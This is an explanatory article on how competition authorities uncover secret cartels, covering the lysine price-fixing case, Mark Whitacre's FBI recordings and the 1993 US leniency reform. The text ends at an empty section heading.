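# How competition authorities uncover secret cartels through leniency and statistical screens

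## What is a secret cartel, and why is it hard to find?

A cartel is a secret agreement among competing firms to fix prices, rig bids or divide customers, so that each can charge more than it could under competition. Competition authorities, such as the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice and the European Commission, investigate and punish cartels. Cartels raise prices in their industries by at least 10 per cent, according to conservative estimates in the *Anti-Cartel Enforcement Manual* (2010, last revised in 2021) of the International Competition Network, an association of these authorities.

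Authorities learn of many cartels from complaints by customers, competitors or employees, and of many others from the cartels' own members. Under a leniency programme, an authority reduces or cancels the punishment of a cartel member that reports the cartel and cooperates. Authorities also run screens, which are statistical tests that flag prices or bids more typical of collusion than of competition. Outsiders can seldom see what the parties to a secret arrangement have agreed or done, and this difficulty also arises outside competition law. For example, AI developers that had promised one another to limit risky work might secretly break the promise.

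### What cartel members agree on

Price fixing is an agreement among competitors to raise, set or hold their prices, even if they don't all charge the same amount. The US Department of Justice's primer *Price Fixing, Bid Rigging, and Market Allocation Schemes* also counts agreements to drop discounts, use a common pricing formula, fix credit terms or stop advertising prices.

Bid rigging is the same offence in markets where the buyer, often a government, invites tenders. The bidders agree beforehand who will win and at what price. The others may stay out or withdraw, but more often they submit cover bids, which are meant to lose but make the tender look competitive. Members may take turns at winning, and the winner may compensate the losers with subcontracts on the same job.

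Under market allocation, firms divide customers, products or territories and do not compete for one another's share. If a rival's customer approaches a firm, the firm refuses or quotes a price too high to accept. Members of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, have adopted a definition of cartels that also covers agreements to restrict output, which raise prices by making goods scarcer (OECD, 2025). The definition excludes restrictions that are reasonably part of a legitimate joint business. All 38 jurisdictions that answered the OECD's 2024 survey prohibit cartel agreements whether or not the authority can show harm, so a cartel member cannot defend itself by arguing that its prices were reasonable.

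### Agreement and imitation

The authority has to show that the firms made an agreement, and similar prices alone do not establish one. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) points out that wheat farmers charge nearly identical prices because their wheat is nearly identical, and a drought raises all those prices together. Petrol stations that raise their prices by the same amount on the same day may be reacting to the cost of crude oil and to the prices posted at nearby stations. If their operators agreed on a common plan, the same price rise may be a crime.

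The harder case is a market with a few large sellers who each know that their rivals will match any price cut and so cancel the gain from it. Each therefore leaves its price unchanged, and vigorous price competition can disappear without any agreement, as the FTC (1999) explained in a paper on such markets. Economists and lawyers call this tacit collusion. In a 1993 case quoted by the law firm Winston & Strawn, the US Supreme Court described it as a process "not in itself unlawful", even though it may raise prices as high as a cartel would.

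In practice, this makes a cartel much harder to prove than to suspect. In *Aircraft Check Servs. Co. v. Verizon Wireless* (2015), as summarised by Justia, plaintiffs accused mobile carriers of colluding over the price of text messages. The appeals court found their circumstantial evidence equally consistent with collusion and with firms watching and copying one another, and the plaintiffs lost. Circumstantial evidence can be enough in law, and the US Department of Justice lists suspicious bid patterns, expense reports and telephone records among the things that can prove an agreement. But price data alone will often fit both collusion and independent copying, and it usually takes a witness or a document from inside the firms to tell them apart.

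### Penalties

In the United States, price fixing, bid rigging and market allocation are crimes under the Sherman Act of 1890. A court can fine a company up to $100 million and an individual up to $1 million, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is more, and can imprison the individual for up to ten years. Victims can sue for three times their losses, and the US Department of Justice warns in its training slides that a convicted firm will usually be excluded from federal contracts. In the European Union, the Commission can fine firms up to 10 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover but cannot imprison anyone. *The future of leniency programmes*, an OECD background note by Lapenta (2023), reports that the bank UBS escaped a fine of €2.5 billion in one cartel case because it had obtained immunity, which is full leniency. EU member states also enforce their own laws. Hungary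 now allows fines of up to 13 per cent of turnover, Ireland allows criminal fines of up to €50 million or 20 per cent of turnover, and Poland has fined individual managers. Of the 38 jurisdictions in the OECD's survey, 63 per cent can fine individuals for cartel conduct and 45 per cent can imprison them.

### Agreeing, watching and punishing

A cartel has trouble controlling its own members even before any authority investigates it. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, the economist George Stigler (1964) assumed that the sellers in a concentrated market would all like to collude, and asked why they so often fail. He argued that they have to police their agreement, which is hard because members can't easily tell who is breaking it.

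Even reaching the agreement takes work. Buyers differ in how much they order, how urgently they need the goods and how promptly they pay, so a cartel that wants the most profit has to agree on different prices for different classes of customer. The members must weigh the extra profit from adding each class against the difficulty of negotiating another price.

Once they have a schedule, every member does better by secretly breaking it. A firm that charges slightly less than the agreed price wins customers from rivals that still charge the full amount. In the study of cartels, this is called cheating, and it means deceiving the other members rather than reporting them to the authority. Because no court will enforce an illegal contract, the members have to watch for cheating themselves.

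Stigler described several ways cartel members can police cheating. They can fix each firm's share of sales, inspect one another's output and compensate any firm that falls short, which removes the reward for cheating. They can assign each buyer to one seller. They can audit one another's books, though a cheat can leave deals out of them. If none of these methods works, they must infer cheating from its results, because a firm that secretly cuts prices gains business it would not otherwise have had. Customers also switch suppliers for ordinary reasons, so the members have to judge whether a rival has gained more customers than chance would explain.

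The more customers a firm secretly gives discounts to, the more likely its rivals are to find out. If a rival has probability *p* of hearing about each discount, and the firm gives discounts to *n* customers, the chance that the rival hears of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at only 1 per cent, 100 discounts give a 63 per cent chance of discovery and 1,000 make it almost certain. Stigler concluded that cartels hold up well when they sell to many small buyers and badly when they sell to a few large ones, because even a single secret discount to a large buyer is worth giving. He made an exception for governments, because when a public authority opens sealed bids and announces every price, the cartel can see at once whether a member undercut the agreed bid.

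Cartel members can deter cheating by watching each other only if they punish the cheats they catch, usually by matching the lower price or starting a price war. Harrington and Chang (2009), in *Modeling the Birth and Death of Cartels*, set out the calculation each member faces. In the simplest case, five equal firms sell the same product, and the slightest undercutting captures the whole market. A cheat earns five times its cartel profit for one period, and then nothing if the price war is permanent. A firm will therefore stay loyal only if the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth at least four periods' cartel profit today. In their model, profits vary from period to period, and the temptation to cheat is greatest in a boom, because the immediate gain grows while the expected future loss stays the same. Some cartels therefore collapse without an authority intervening.

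### The evidence members hold against one another

Cartel members have to coordinate with and check on one another, so they cannot avoid witnesses as a lone burglar can. In *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, Spagnolo argues that they inevitably end up with information about one another's offences that they could give to the authorities. He treats this information as the foundation of every leniency programme.

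The better a cartel polices itself, the more evidence it leaves. Stigler thought fixed market shares were probably the most efficient defence against cheating, but noted that they may require payments between firms and leave "indelible traces in the output records". Meetings leave travel claims and diary entries. When one firm prepares a rival's cover bid, the two firms' bids may contain the same calculation or the same spelling mistake. More people also know about the cartel than agreed to it, since sales staff have to carry out the plan, and any of them may fall out with the firm.

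Nearly all of this evidence, however, lies inside the firms. A buyer who pays too much sees the price but cannot tell whether competition produced it. Unlike most robbery victims, most victims of a cartel do not know that they have been wronged, so they have nothing to report.

### Why the number of cases misleads

As a result, nobody knows how many cartels exist. Authorities and researchers see only discovered cartels, and a change in that number can mean opposite things. Suppose 100 cartels are operating and the authority catches 10 per cent of them in a year, or ten cartels. A reform that halves the number of cartels and doubles the chance of catching each one would still produce ten cases, as would a reform with no effect. If cases rise to 15, the authority may have become better at detecting cartels, or there may be 150 of them.

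Spagnolo points out that the convictions authorities advertise may not show that their policy works. The main purpose of the law is to stop cartels from forming, and a completely successful policy would leave nothing to prosecute. He favours leniency and admits to strong views on it, but he wrote of its success that "we don't know it". Decades earlier, Stigler noticed a related bias in the published history of cartels. It includes many conspiracies that secret price-cutting destroyed, partly because those that kept their members in line were less likely to be discovered.

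Other hidden crimes, such as tax evasion and extortion, raise the same difficulty, but a tax authority can at least audit a random sample of returns. Harrington and Chang doubt that anyone could sample industries for collusion in that way, and propose looking at how long discovered cartels had lasted. A more effective policy should first destroy the fragile cartels, which tend to be short-lived, so those discovered afterwards will have lasted longer on average. A rise in average duration soon after a reform therefore suggests that the reform is working. This inference depends on a model, as does every estimate of the share of cartels that authorities catch, but outsiders can observe how long the discovered cartels lasted.

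### How authorities learn of cartels

The International Competition Network divides detection methods into reactive ones, in which the authority waits for others to bring it information, and proactive ones, in which the authority looks for cartels itself. The Network concedes that this distinction is rough.

Complaints are the oldest reactive method. They come from customers, competitors, procurement officers who notice the same firms taking turns winning contracts, and occasionally a firm that the cartel invited to join. Leniency applications come from cartel members, who have direct knowledge of the cartel. Authorities also hear from whistleblowers, typically employees who know of the cartel but took no part, and from informants, who may have participated. Several authorities pay for such information.

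In the network's 2009 survey, member agencies ranked complaints as the most common source of detection, followed by leniency and then informants. Only 21 agencies replied, and one remarked that most complaints lead nowhere. The OECD, by contrast, says leniency has traditionally been the most significant method, and the figures Lapenta collects support this for countries with established programmes. In a 2017 survey, the share of cartel cases detected through leniency ranged from about half in Canada, Germany, Korea and New Zealand to 80 per cent in the EU. These shares cover only detected cartels, and a type of cartel whose members never confess would hardly show up in them.

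An authority can look for cartels itself by studying industries where collusion would be easy, following the trade press, exchanging information with other agencies, or tracking people who took part in earlier cartels. It can also run screens. Some screens identify markets with few sellers and standardised products, where a cartel is more likely to form, while others check prices and bids for signs of an existing cartel. A screen gives the authority a reason to investigate, but proving a cartel requires other evidence. Some authorities also approach a firm they suspect and explain the benefits of leniency, though the firm may destroy its files instead of applying.

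The OECD classes dawn raids, which are unannounced searches of company premises, among the powers for gathering evidence, though they often appear in lists of detection methods. An authority normally needs a suspicion before it can search, so a raid tends to confirm a cartel that somebody has already pointed out, though it may also uncover others. According to Lapenta, 36 of Spain's 86 cartel decisions between 2010 and 2022 began with a leniency application, and eight more began with material on other offences that officials found during the searches that followed.

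An informant may also agree to stay in the cartel and collect evidence under the authority's direction, at some personal risk. The authority then has someone in the room while the members make their agreement, as the FBI had in the lysine cartel of the 1990s, so it does not have to reconstruct the agreement from prices or old files.

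## How did an insider expose the lysine cartel?

Lysine is an amino acid that farmers feed to pigs and chickens to make them grow. From 1992 to 1995, its five main producers fixed its price worldwide, and for most of that time one of their executives was recording them for the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The recordings, the members' papers and the testimony of several participants became public at a trial in Chicago. Judge Kanne (2000) described the events in detail in *United States of America v. Michael D. Andreas and Terrance S. Wilson*, a federal appeals court's review of the convictions.

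### The price war

Producers make lysine by fermenting sugar. One firm's lysine is as good as another's, so buyers choose almost entirely on price. Until 1991 three firms dominated the market: Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko of Japan, and Sewon of South Korea. Ajinomoto alone had up to half of world sales. The three had sometimes fixed prices, at levels as high as $3 a pound.

In 1989 Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an Illinois company that processes maize and soybeans, announced that it would build the largest lysine plant in the world. It began production in 1991, and a second Korean firm, Cheil Jedang, entered at about the same time. According to White's *Lysine and Price Fixing* (1999), the price of lysine fell from about $1.65 a pound in the late 1980s to below $1.20 by January 1991 and 64 cents in July 1992. ADM's production costs were apparently around 70 cents a pound, and its rivals, with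 older and smaller plants, had higher costs.

### Prices first, quotas later

In June 1992 Kyowa Hakko arranged a meeting with Ajinomoto and ADM in Mexico City, partly to stay beyond the reach of US antitrust law. ADM sent Terrance Wilson, who ran its corn processing division, and Mark Whitacre, the young biochemist in charge of lysine. The three companies easily agreed to raise the price to $1.05 a pound in North America and Europe by October, and to as much as $1.20 by December. They assumed the Japanese firms could persuade the Koreans to follow.

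The companies could not agree on how much each would sell. ADM wanted a third of the market. Ajinomoto would not accept ADM, a newcomer, as an equal and doubted that it could make so much lysine, so Whitacre invited Ajinomoto's officials to inspect ADM's plant. Meanwhile, the companies followed Whitacre's recommendation to raise prices, and the price climbed to $1.05.

All five producers met in Paris in October 1992, using a fake agenda that listed animal rights and the environment, and confirmed their prices. But they still had no quotas. By the following spring they were cheating on the agreement, and the price had dropped again. In Vancouver that June, the Asian firms proposed quotas, but Wilson refused because ADM would have received less than a third of the total.

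Senior executives agreed on how to divide the market in October 1993, in Irvine, California. Michael Andreas, ADM's vice chairman, told Kazutoshi Yamada of Ajinomoto that ADM would flood the market unless it could sell more than it had the year before. He then accepted less than a third of the market in return for a large part of its growth. They expected sales of 245,000 tons in 1994 and allotted 84,000 to Ajinomoto, 67,000 to ADM, 46,000 to Kyowa and 34,000 to Sewon. That left 14,000 for Cheil, which the others had kept out of the talks because it asked for too much. Cheil joined the agreement the following March, when they offered it 17,000.

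At another meeting in Tokyo, Wilson proposed a way to enforce the quotas. Each producer would telephone its monthly sales to Kanji Mimoto, an Ajinomoto manager. Any firm that finished the year above its quota would buy lysine from the firms that had finished below theirs. If ADM had cut its price and taken 3,000 tons of business from Kyowa, it would have had to buy 3,000 tons from Kyowa at the end of the year, having earned less on every ton it sold at the lower price. Stigler had described much the same remedy for cheating three decades earlier. Mimoto later testified that once the other members guaranteed his company's volume, "lowering the price is very silly". The price held in early 1994, and every member ended that year fairly close to its quota.

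### Whitacre and the FBI

By the time of the Irvine meeting, the FBI had been listening for almost a year, though it had not gone to ADM to look for a cartel. In 1992 Whitacre had begun to steal from the company by submitting false invoices from outside firms, which passed the money on to his foreign bank accounts. To hide the thefts, he falsely told Andreas that an Ajinomoto engineer had offered, for $10 million, to name a saboteur who was contaminating ADM's plant. The story was believable because fermentation plants have to be kept sterile and ADM's had been giving trouble.

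Dwayne Andreas, ADM's longtime head, took the sabotage claim seriously enough to call the CIA, which passed the matter to the FBI. An FBI agent, Brian Shepard, then asked to tap Whitacre's home telephone to record the next demand for money. Whitacre knew that nobody would call, so he confessed that he had made up the saboteur and, to save himself, agreed to help the FBI investigate price fixing at ADM. He did not mention his embezzlement, which he continued.

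Whitacre began recording on 9 November 1992 and made between 120 and 130 tapes over two and a half years. He carried one recorder in his coat and another in his briefcase, while the FBI filmed the cartel's meetings with hidden cameras. *Caught in the Act* (Hammond, 2005), a speech by a senior US Department of Justice official, describes some of the recordings. In Irvine, the participants used an easel to work out how to divide 14,000 tons of expected growth. In Hawaii in March 1994, they set the US truckload price at $1.16 a pound, starting the next day, and discussed using a trade association as the "perfect cover" for their meetings.

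The last meeting that Hammond showed took place in Atlanta in January 1995, during a poultry convention that many of the cartel's customers were attending. The executives arrived at staggered times to avoid being noticed together. They joked that one empty chair was for Tyson Foods, their largest US customer, and another was for the FBI. An FBI agent dressed as a hotel employee then knocked at the door to return the briefcase that Whitacre had left in the restaurant with a recorder inside it.

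The recordings caught the members in the act of agreeing, which price data alone could not have proved.

### The raids, the pleas and the trial

On 27 June 1995 the FBI searched ADM's offices in Decatur, Illinois, and those of an Ajinomoto subsidiary in Chicago, and the cartel ended. The subsidiary alerted Ajinomoto in Tokyo, which began destroying its files. Mimoto overlooked some papers that he kept at home and later gave them to the FBI. They included internal reports of the Mexico City and Paris meetings, which took place before Whitacre began recording.

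In August 1996 Ajinomoto, Kyowa and Sewon's US subsidiary, each with one executive, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $20 million in total. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Archer Daniels Midland Co. to Plead Guilty and Pay $100 Million* (1996), the official in charge of criminal cases said their cooperation had been "highly significant" in bringing about ADM's plea that October. ADM's $100 million fine was then the largest in US antitrust history. CNNfn's *ADM to plead guilty* (1996) reported that $70 million was for lysine and $30 million for citric acid. Cheil pleaded guilty in December and paid $1.25 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Top ADM Executives, Japanese Executive, Indicted in Lysine Price Fixing Conspiracy* (1996).

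ADM's plea did not protect its senior executives. A grand jury indicted Andreas, Wilson, Whitacre and Yamada, who was still a fugitive in 2000. At the trial in 1998, Andreas's lawyer reminded the jury that competitors may legally exchange information about prices and quantities. The Agribusiness Examiner (1998) reported that he played down the rest of the talk on the tapes as "bluster and bluffing". Mimoto and other former cartel members testified for the government. After two months the jury convicted all three ADM men, and the judge sentenced Andreas and Wilson to two years in prison each.

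On appeal they argued, among other things, that US sentencing rules should count only the lysine sold at or above the agreed price. Kanne called this "ridiculous". If a cartel agrees to raise a price from 70 cents to $1.05, a customer who pays $1.04 has also been harmed. The court presumed that the agreement had affected every sale made while it operated, unless the defendants could prove otherwise, and accepted $168 million as the value of the affected sales. It upheld the convictions and sent both men back for longer sentences, because the trial judge had overlooked their part in leading the cartel.

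Ajinomoto offered its evidence to the European Commission in July 1996, a year after the US raids and just after the Commission had adopted a leniency policy. *Commission fines ADM, Ajinomoto, others in lysine cartel* (2000) put the total fines at almost €110 million. Ajinomoto's fine was reduced by 50 per cent. It could not get a larger reduction because it had been a ringleader and had not disclosed the Asian producers' earlier cartel. Sewon, which had disclosed the earlier cartel, also received 50 per cent. Several companies traded evidence for lighter punishment, but only after the FBI had exposed them.

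### How much did buyers lose?

Buyers of lysine had also sued, and in April 1996 ADM and the two Japanese firms offered $45 million to settle. Some buyers thought this far too low. The economist John Connor supported them in an expert report, which he reprinted in *Archer Daniels Midland* (1998). He estimated that the cartel had cost its US customers $165–180 million, so trebled damages would come to about $500 million.

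Any such estimate depends on the price buyers would have paid without the cartel. Connor used 70 cents, roughly ADM's cost, and assumed that the cartel had raised prices for 36 months between August 1992 and December 1995. White, who had been an expert for ADM's lawyers, disputed both assumptions. He argued that with four or five sellers, high barriers to entry and more than a thousand buyers, the price would have stayed well above cost even without an agreement. The price averaged 94 cents in the six months after the raids. He also thought that the price rises of late 1992 might have been seasonal, and that the cartel had affected prices for only 17 to 19 months from the autumn of 1993, when prices became unusually steady.

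These choices greatly affect the estimated loss. At the Hawaii price of $1.16, a buyer lost 46 cents a pound by Connor's benchmark and 22 cents by White's. Using White's benchmark and halving the number of months would cut Connor's total by roughly three-quarters, leaving a loss, before trebling, not far from the $45 million on offer. This is only a rough guide to the size of the disagreement, because the true figure depends on each month's prices and sales.

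White is more convincing about cost, since firms that could see each other's prices had little reason to keep selling at 70 cents. But his benchmark of 94 cents may be too high, because firms that have set prices together for three years may not compete hard as soon as they stop meeting. He conceded that this was possible, and Connor had counted the six months behind that benchmark as part of the damage. White's steady period begins in the month when Andreas and Yamada agreed on quotas, which fits the members' testimony that their earlier agreements kept breaking down. However, the 1992 price rise was hardly just seasonal, since Ajinomoto's papers recorded a target of $1.05 that the price then reached. Kanne's court concluded that the cartel had raised prices, with fluctuations, for nearly three years from the summer of 1992.

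### An offender as informant

Whitacre went to prison mainly for stealing from ADM. His agreement with the government protected him from prosecution for price fixing, but he lost that protection when prosecutors learned of the embezzlement, part of which he had committed while working for them. Kanne put the thefts at $9 million or more. Whitacre was already serving nine years for them when the jury convicted him alongside the men he had recorded.

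Mark Whitacre was a bad witness in almost every respect. He lied to the FBI, failed polygraph tests, told his gardener that he was a mole, and imagined that he would become president of ADM once his superiors went to prison. He telephoned Ajinomoto and Kyowa 114 times and did not record or document 80 of the calls, although the FBI required him to. The trial judge found that the FBI's supervision of him came close to gross negligence.

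Andreas and Wilson argued that someone as dishonest as Whitacre must have left out conversations that would have helped them. The appeals court could not see how his dishonesty had "affected the accuracy of his recording equipment". The conversations on the tapes were complete, other people who had been in the room confirmed them, and an expert found no sign of editing. The defendants had no evidence that Whitacre had left out anything in their favour. This reasoning is convincing about the recorded conversations but weaker about the missing calls, since a defendant can hardly prove what an unrecorded conversation contained. The government's case withstood this gap because it had so much other evidence, but it would have been very weak if it had rested on Whitacre's word.

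Using him also meant that the cartel's customers kept paying its prices while the FBI gathered evidence. The FBI knew about the price fixing from November 1992 but did not stop it until June 1995.

In *Cartels, Agency Costs, and Finding Virtue in Faithless Agents* (2008), the law professor Christopher Leslie treats Whitacre as an extreme case of a general weakness of cartels, which is that a company can join one only through its employees. They attend the meetings, exchange the figures and carry out the agreement, so each of them can expose it, and unlike the company, each can go to prison. Economists usually regard disloyal employees as harmful to their employer, but Leslie argues that the public benefits from their disloyalty when the employer is committing a crime. He argues that the law should encourage it with immunity, money and harsher punishment for those who stay silent.

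Firms can protect themselves by telling fewer people. According to a prosecutor in the lysine case, ADM did not tell its sales staff about the price fixing because a salesman might move to another company and report it. But salespeople who don't know about a cartel may compete by accident, and the other members may mistake this for cheating. It is also hard for a firm to get rid of someone who knows too much. Leslie cites evidence that some people at ADM knew of Whitacre's thefts but could not risk dismissing him.

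One objection is that rewarding betrayal will produce false accusations. Leslie thinks this danger is exaggerated, because lying to investigators is a crime and prosecutors will not proceed on one person's word. Whitacre's case complicates both positions. He falsely accused a real engineer at a rival firm, and his own company's leaders believed him. He could not sustain the story as soon as an investigator proposed to check it, but his account of the cartel held up through two and a half years of investigation.

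Whitacre's confession did not earn ADM immunity, because US policy grants a company immunity only if the company itself confesses, and ADM paid a record fine. The lysine case is therefore poor evidence that cartel members will compete to confess first. It is also weak evidence that insiders can be relied on to come forward. Whitacre talked because he was about to be caught in a lie about something else, and Leslie suspects that without that "moment of panic" the cartel would probably still have been running when Leslie wrote, sixteen years later.

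### From lysine to citric acid

In Hawaii, Wilson had told Cheil that the lysine cartel would work almost exactly like the one that producers of citric acid, a flavouring and preservative, were already running. In October 1996, days before ADM's plea, prosecutors interviewed Barrie Cox, who had sold citric acid for ADM in Europe and reported to Wilson. They promised not to use his statements against him, and he described monthly sales reports to one member, quotas based on past sales, a trade association used as cover, and a rule that any firm that exceeded its quota had to buy from those that fell short.

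The inquiry later exposed cartels in three more chemicals: sodium gluconate, sodium erythorbate and maltol. Hammond counted 10 companies and 11 individuals convicted across the five connected investigations, and more than $225 million in US fines. The European Commission opened its own citric acid case in 1997, after learning of the US charges, and fined five companies €135 million in 2001.

Investigators could still miss a cartel when a company lied. The Swiss drug maker Hoffmann-La Roche pleaded guilty in a citric acid cartel case in 1997 and promised to cooperate. Prosecutors asked two of its executives, who also handled vitamins, about that business, and both denied knowing of any cartel. *Fighting Cartels* (Hammond, 2000) reports that prosecutors later learned Roche had been leading a worldwide vitamin cartel for years and continued to do so after the interviews. Another member, the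 French company Rhône-Poulenc, provided the information that broke the cartel. It came forward under a leniency policy that the Department of Justice had rewritten in 1993, while Whitacre was still making his tapes.

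## What did the 1993 US leniency reform change?

The policy that Rhône-Poulenc used dates back to 1978, but few companies applied under its original form. *The U.S. Corporate Leniency Policy*, by the former prosecutor Klawiter (2019), traces it to a single deal in which a prominent antitrust lawyer offered the Department of Justice's Antitrust Division evidence of a cartel it knew nothing about. In return, the Division agreed not to prosecute the company or its executives. In April 1978 John Shenefield, who ran the Division, told an audience of company lawyers that this was now general policy.

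Under the 1978 policy, a company could escape prosecution by confessing before the Division began to investigate. But officials weighed seven factors in each case and could still refuse immunity, so the company's lawyers could not tell it beforehand whether a confession would bring immunity or a conviction. Once an investigation had begun, the company could not get immunity, however useful its evidence.

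According to Hammond (2004), in *Cornerstones Of An Effective Leniency Program*, the Division received about one application a year, and the policy exposed no international cartels. Anne Bingaman, who took charge of the Division in 1993, called the policy "somewhat successful" in *Change And Continuity In Antitrust Enforcement* (Bingaman, 1993) because a number of companies had come forward. But she thought it was too rigid once an investigation had begun, and that some companies had probably stayed away because their lawyers could not promise them immunity.

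### Three changes

Bingaman announced the new policy on 10 August 1993. Most importantly, it made immunity automatic for a company that confesses before an investigation begins and meets six conditions. The Division could no longer refuse such a company, even one it would have liked to prosecute. Hammond later said that officials had "had to swallow hard" over some applicants. He thought giving up the power to refuse was worth it, because companies had applied "in direct proportion" to how well they could predict the result.

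The reform also allowed immunity after an investigation had begun. Immunity is less certain at that stage because the Division must judge whether granting it would be unfair to others. This test is harder to meet the closer the Division is to having enough evidence to convict the applicant. Companies that come forward early can also lose automatic immunity and face this test, for example if a customer has already complained to the Division about the cartel.

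Finally, when a company qualifies automatically, its directors, officers and employees also escape prosecution if they admit their part and cooperate. Without this protection, an executive who decided that the company should confess might go to prison. If the company qualifies only by the alternative route, the Division decides separately whether to protect each person.

The Department of Justice's *Corporate Leniency Policy*, the text issued that August, set these conditions:

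| | Automatic immunity | Alternative route |
|---|---|---|
| What the Division already knows | Nothing about the cartel from any other source | Too little to make the applicant's conviction likely |
| Place in the queue | First, since nobody else may have reported | First to qualify |
| Ending the offence | Prompt and effective action to leave the cartel after discovering it | The same |
| Cooperation | Candid, complete and continuing | The same, and it must advance the investigation |
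| Who confesses | The company, not just individual executives | The same |
| Victims | Compensation where possible | The same |
| Role in the cartel | Did not coerce others, and clearly was not the leader or originator | The Division weighs this when it considers fairness to others |

Only one company per cartel can receive leniency, so US officials use "leniency", "amnesty" and "immunity" interchangeably. A company that applies second, sometimes only hours later, can still plead guilty and negotiate a smaller fine, but it will have a criminal conviction.

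Hammond (2000) explained in *Detecting And Deterring Cartel Activity Through An Effective Leniency Program* that the condition about leaders disqualifies a company only if it was the cartel's single ringleader. If two of five members led the cartel together, all five can apply. Some very guilty companies can therefore avoid prosecution, but each member has more reason to fear that another will confess.

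In 1994 the Division added a separate policy for individuals who come forward on their own. They must report before an investigation, cooperate fully, and not have coerced anyone or led the cartel. Few individuals have applied compared with companies, but Hammond argued that the policy was valuable mainly because it prompted companies to apply. For example, a secretary might tell her company's lawyer that her boss has been exchanging price lists with competitors. Even if the directors are innocent and want to dismiss the boss, he or the secretary may go to the Division first. The company therefore risks losing its chance of immunity while it decides what to do.

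### Larger fines

Companies were slow to confess after the 1993 reform. Klawiter recalls that many defence lawyers expected their clients to stay silent while the legal maximum fine for a company was $10 million. The largest antitrust fine a US court had imposed by then was less than $3 million. The Antitrust Division could already seek an alternative fine of twice the gain or loss, but in May 1996 it declined to seek one against a bakery company even though the judge invited it to.

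That October it did so for the first time, to obtain ADM's $100 million fine. Klawiter says this was when defence lawyers began persuading guilty clients to apply for leniency. The case that made the new policy attractive was built on secret recordings rather than a company's confession, so the larger fines must explain part of what followed. Hammond himself held that a leniency programme needs severe punishment, a real fear of detection and predictable rules.

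By November 2000 applications had risen more than tenfold. *Status Report* (Hammond, 2002) put them at more than one a month, and by 2004 Hammond reported a nearly twentyfold increase over the old policy. Companies had paid over $2.5 billion in US antitrust fines since 1997, more than 90 per cent of it in investigations that a leniency applicant had assisted. The Division was then investigating more than 50 suspected international cartels.

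### What the others paid

The vitamin cartel produced the largest fines of this period. The Division had been investigating the industry for more than two years when Rhône-Poulenc confessed in about 1999. It had already found cartels in smaller products such as niacin and choline chloride, and evidence from those cases had begun to point to the much bigger markets for vitamins A, C and E. According to Hammond, these leads prompted Rhône-Poulenc to apply for leniency.

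The company paid no US criminal fine. Its evidence led directly to guilty pleas from Hoffmann-La Roche, which paid $500 million, and the German company BASF, which paid $225 million. The Division eventually found cartels in 12 vitamin markets and prosecuted 12 companies and 14 individuals. Fines came to nearly $1 billion, and 11 executives went to prison. Six of them were Europeans who travelled to the United States to plead guilty even though it could not have extradited them.

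The United States also could not extradite Rhône-Poulenc's French executives, so Hammond thought the company had probably confessed more to avoid a conviction and a heavy fine than to keep them out of prison. The 1978 policy would probably not have helped the company, because the Division was already investigating its industry. The vitamin case therefore supports allowing immunity after an investigation has begun, but it is weaker evidence that companies will confess when nobody suspects them.

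In the cartel that sold graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use in electric furnaces, the successful leniency applicant had played only a minor part and missed the most important meetings. It could not prove the whole case, but it told the Division enough to obtain search warrants for several other members' offices. The others began to plead guilty soon after they learned an insider was cooperating.

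The applicant paid no fine. The next company to come forward paid $32.5 million, the one after that $110 million and a fourth $135 million. Mitsubishi, which the Division charged with helping the cartel, went to trial, lost and was fined $134 million. The fines rose steeply with delay, but delay was not the only reason they differed. US fines also depend heavily on how much each company sold at the cartel's prices.

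A company that came forward second could still pay a large fine, even if it cooperated. One member of a marine construction cartel agreed to plead guilty soon after the investigation became public and provided what Hammond called "very valuable cooperation". It received a large discount but still paid $49 million. The auction house Sotheby's paid $45 million after another member of its cartel obtained immunity.

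### The department's claim

In 2000 Hammond said that leniency had cracked more international cartels in five years than the Division's search warrants, secret recordings and FBI interrogations combined. He repeated the claim in 2004. Daniel Glad, who now leads US criminal antitrust enforcement, made a weaker claim in May 2026. He said in *Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General for Criminal Enforcement Daniel Glad Delivers Remarks* that leniency had detected more of these cartels than "any other single tool", and cited earlier officials' speeches, including Hammond's.

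All these statements come from the department that runs the programme, and the speeches do not list the cartels it counted. Outsiders would struggle to make their own count because the Division keeps an applicant's identity secret unless the applicant discloses it or agrees to disclosure, or a court orders it. The 90 per cent figure also covers every investigation that an applicant assisted, including the vitamin case, which the Division had opened long before anyone received immunity for it. An applicant's testimony may have been essential to the convictions in that case even if leniency did not uncover the cartel. Economists have since tried to measure the programme's effect independently.

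Hammond's own figures show that leniency depended heavily on other investigations. More than half of the international investigations open in 2004 had begun with leads from an investigation of a separate market. Prosecutors would ask executives under oath whether they knew of cartels in any other product, and check which other products the guilty ones had been in charge of selling.

### Credit for a second cartel, markers and civil damages

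The Division also began to reward companies for reporting these other cartels. A company under investigation for fixing the price of one product may find that a rival has already obtained immunity. Under a policy called Amnesty Plus, the company can still report a cartel in another product. It receives immunity for that offence and a further reduction in its fine for the first.

If a company stays silent about a second cartel and the Division discovers it later, prosecutors may ask for a fine or prison sentence at or above the top of the normal range, a policy they call Penalty Plus. The German chemical company Hoechst could have reported a cartel during an earlier prosecution but did not. It later paid a $12 million fine for that cartel, which had affected only $17 million of its sales. If Hoechst had reported in time, it would have paid no fine, and its immunity would have protected three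 of its executives.

Companies that have not finished investigating can also now ask the Division for a marker, which holds their place as first in the queue. *7-3.000*, the chapter on criminal antitrust enforcement in the Department of Justice's manual, requires a company's lawyer to name the client and the product, describe the suspected offence in general terms, and say that the client has found some evidence of it. While the company holds the marker, nobody else can get one for the same cartel.

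If the company then provides enough information, the Division sends it a letter granting immunity on condition that it keeps cooperating. The final letter normally comes only after all the prosecutions have ended, and until then the company can lose its protection. Klawiter knew of only one case in which the Division had publicly tried to expel an applicant. The Division believed that the applicant, Stolt-Nielsen, had misled it about when the company left the cartel.

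Immunity from prosecution does not stop customers from suing, and a confession may help them win. In June 2004, Congress passed a law that reduced this risk for leniency applicants and raised the maximum prison sentence for cartel offences from three years to ten. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Updates Antitrust Leniency FAQs* (2022) explains that an applicant that meets certain further requirements no longer has to pay triple damages. If its share of the overcharge was $50 million, it would owe $50 million instead of $150 million. The other cartel members remain liable for triple damages. The applicant's lower damages and the longer prison sentences both strengthened the incentive to confess first.

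### The spread abroad

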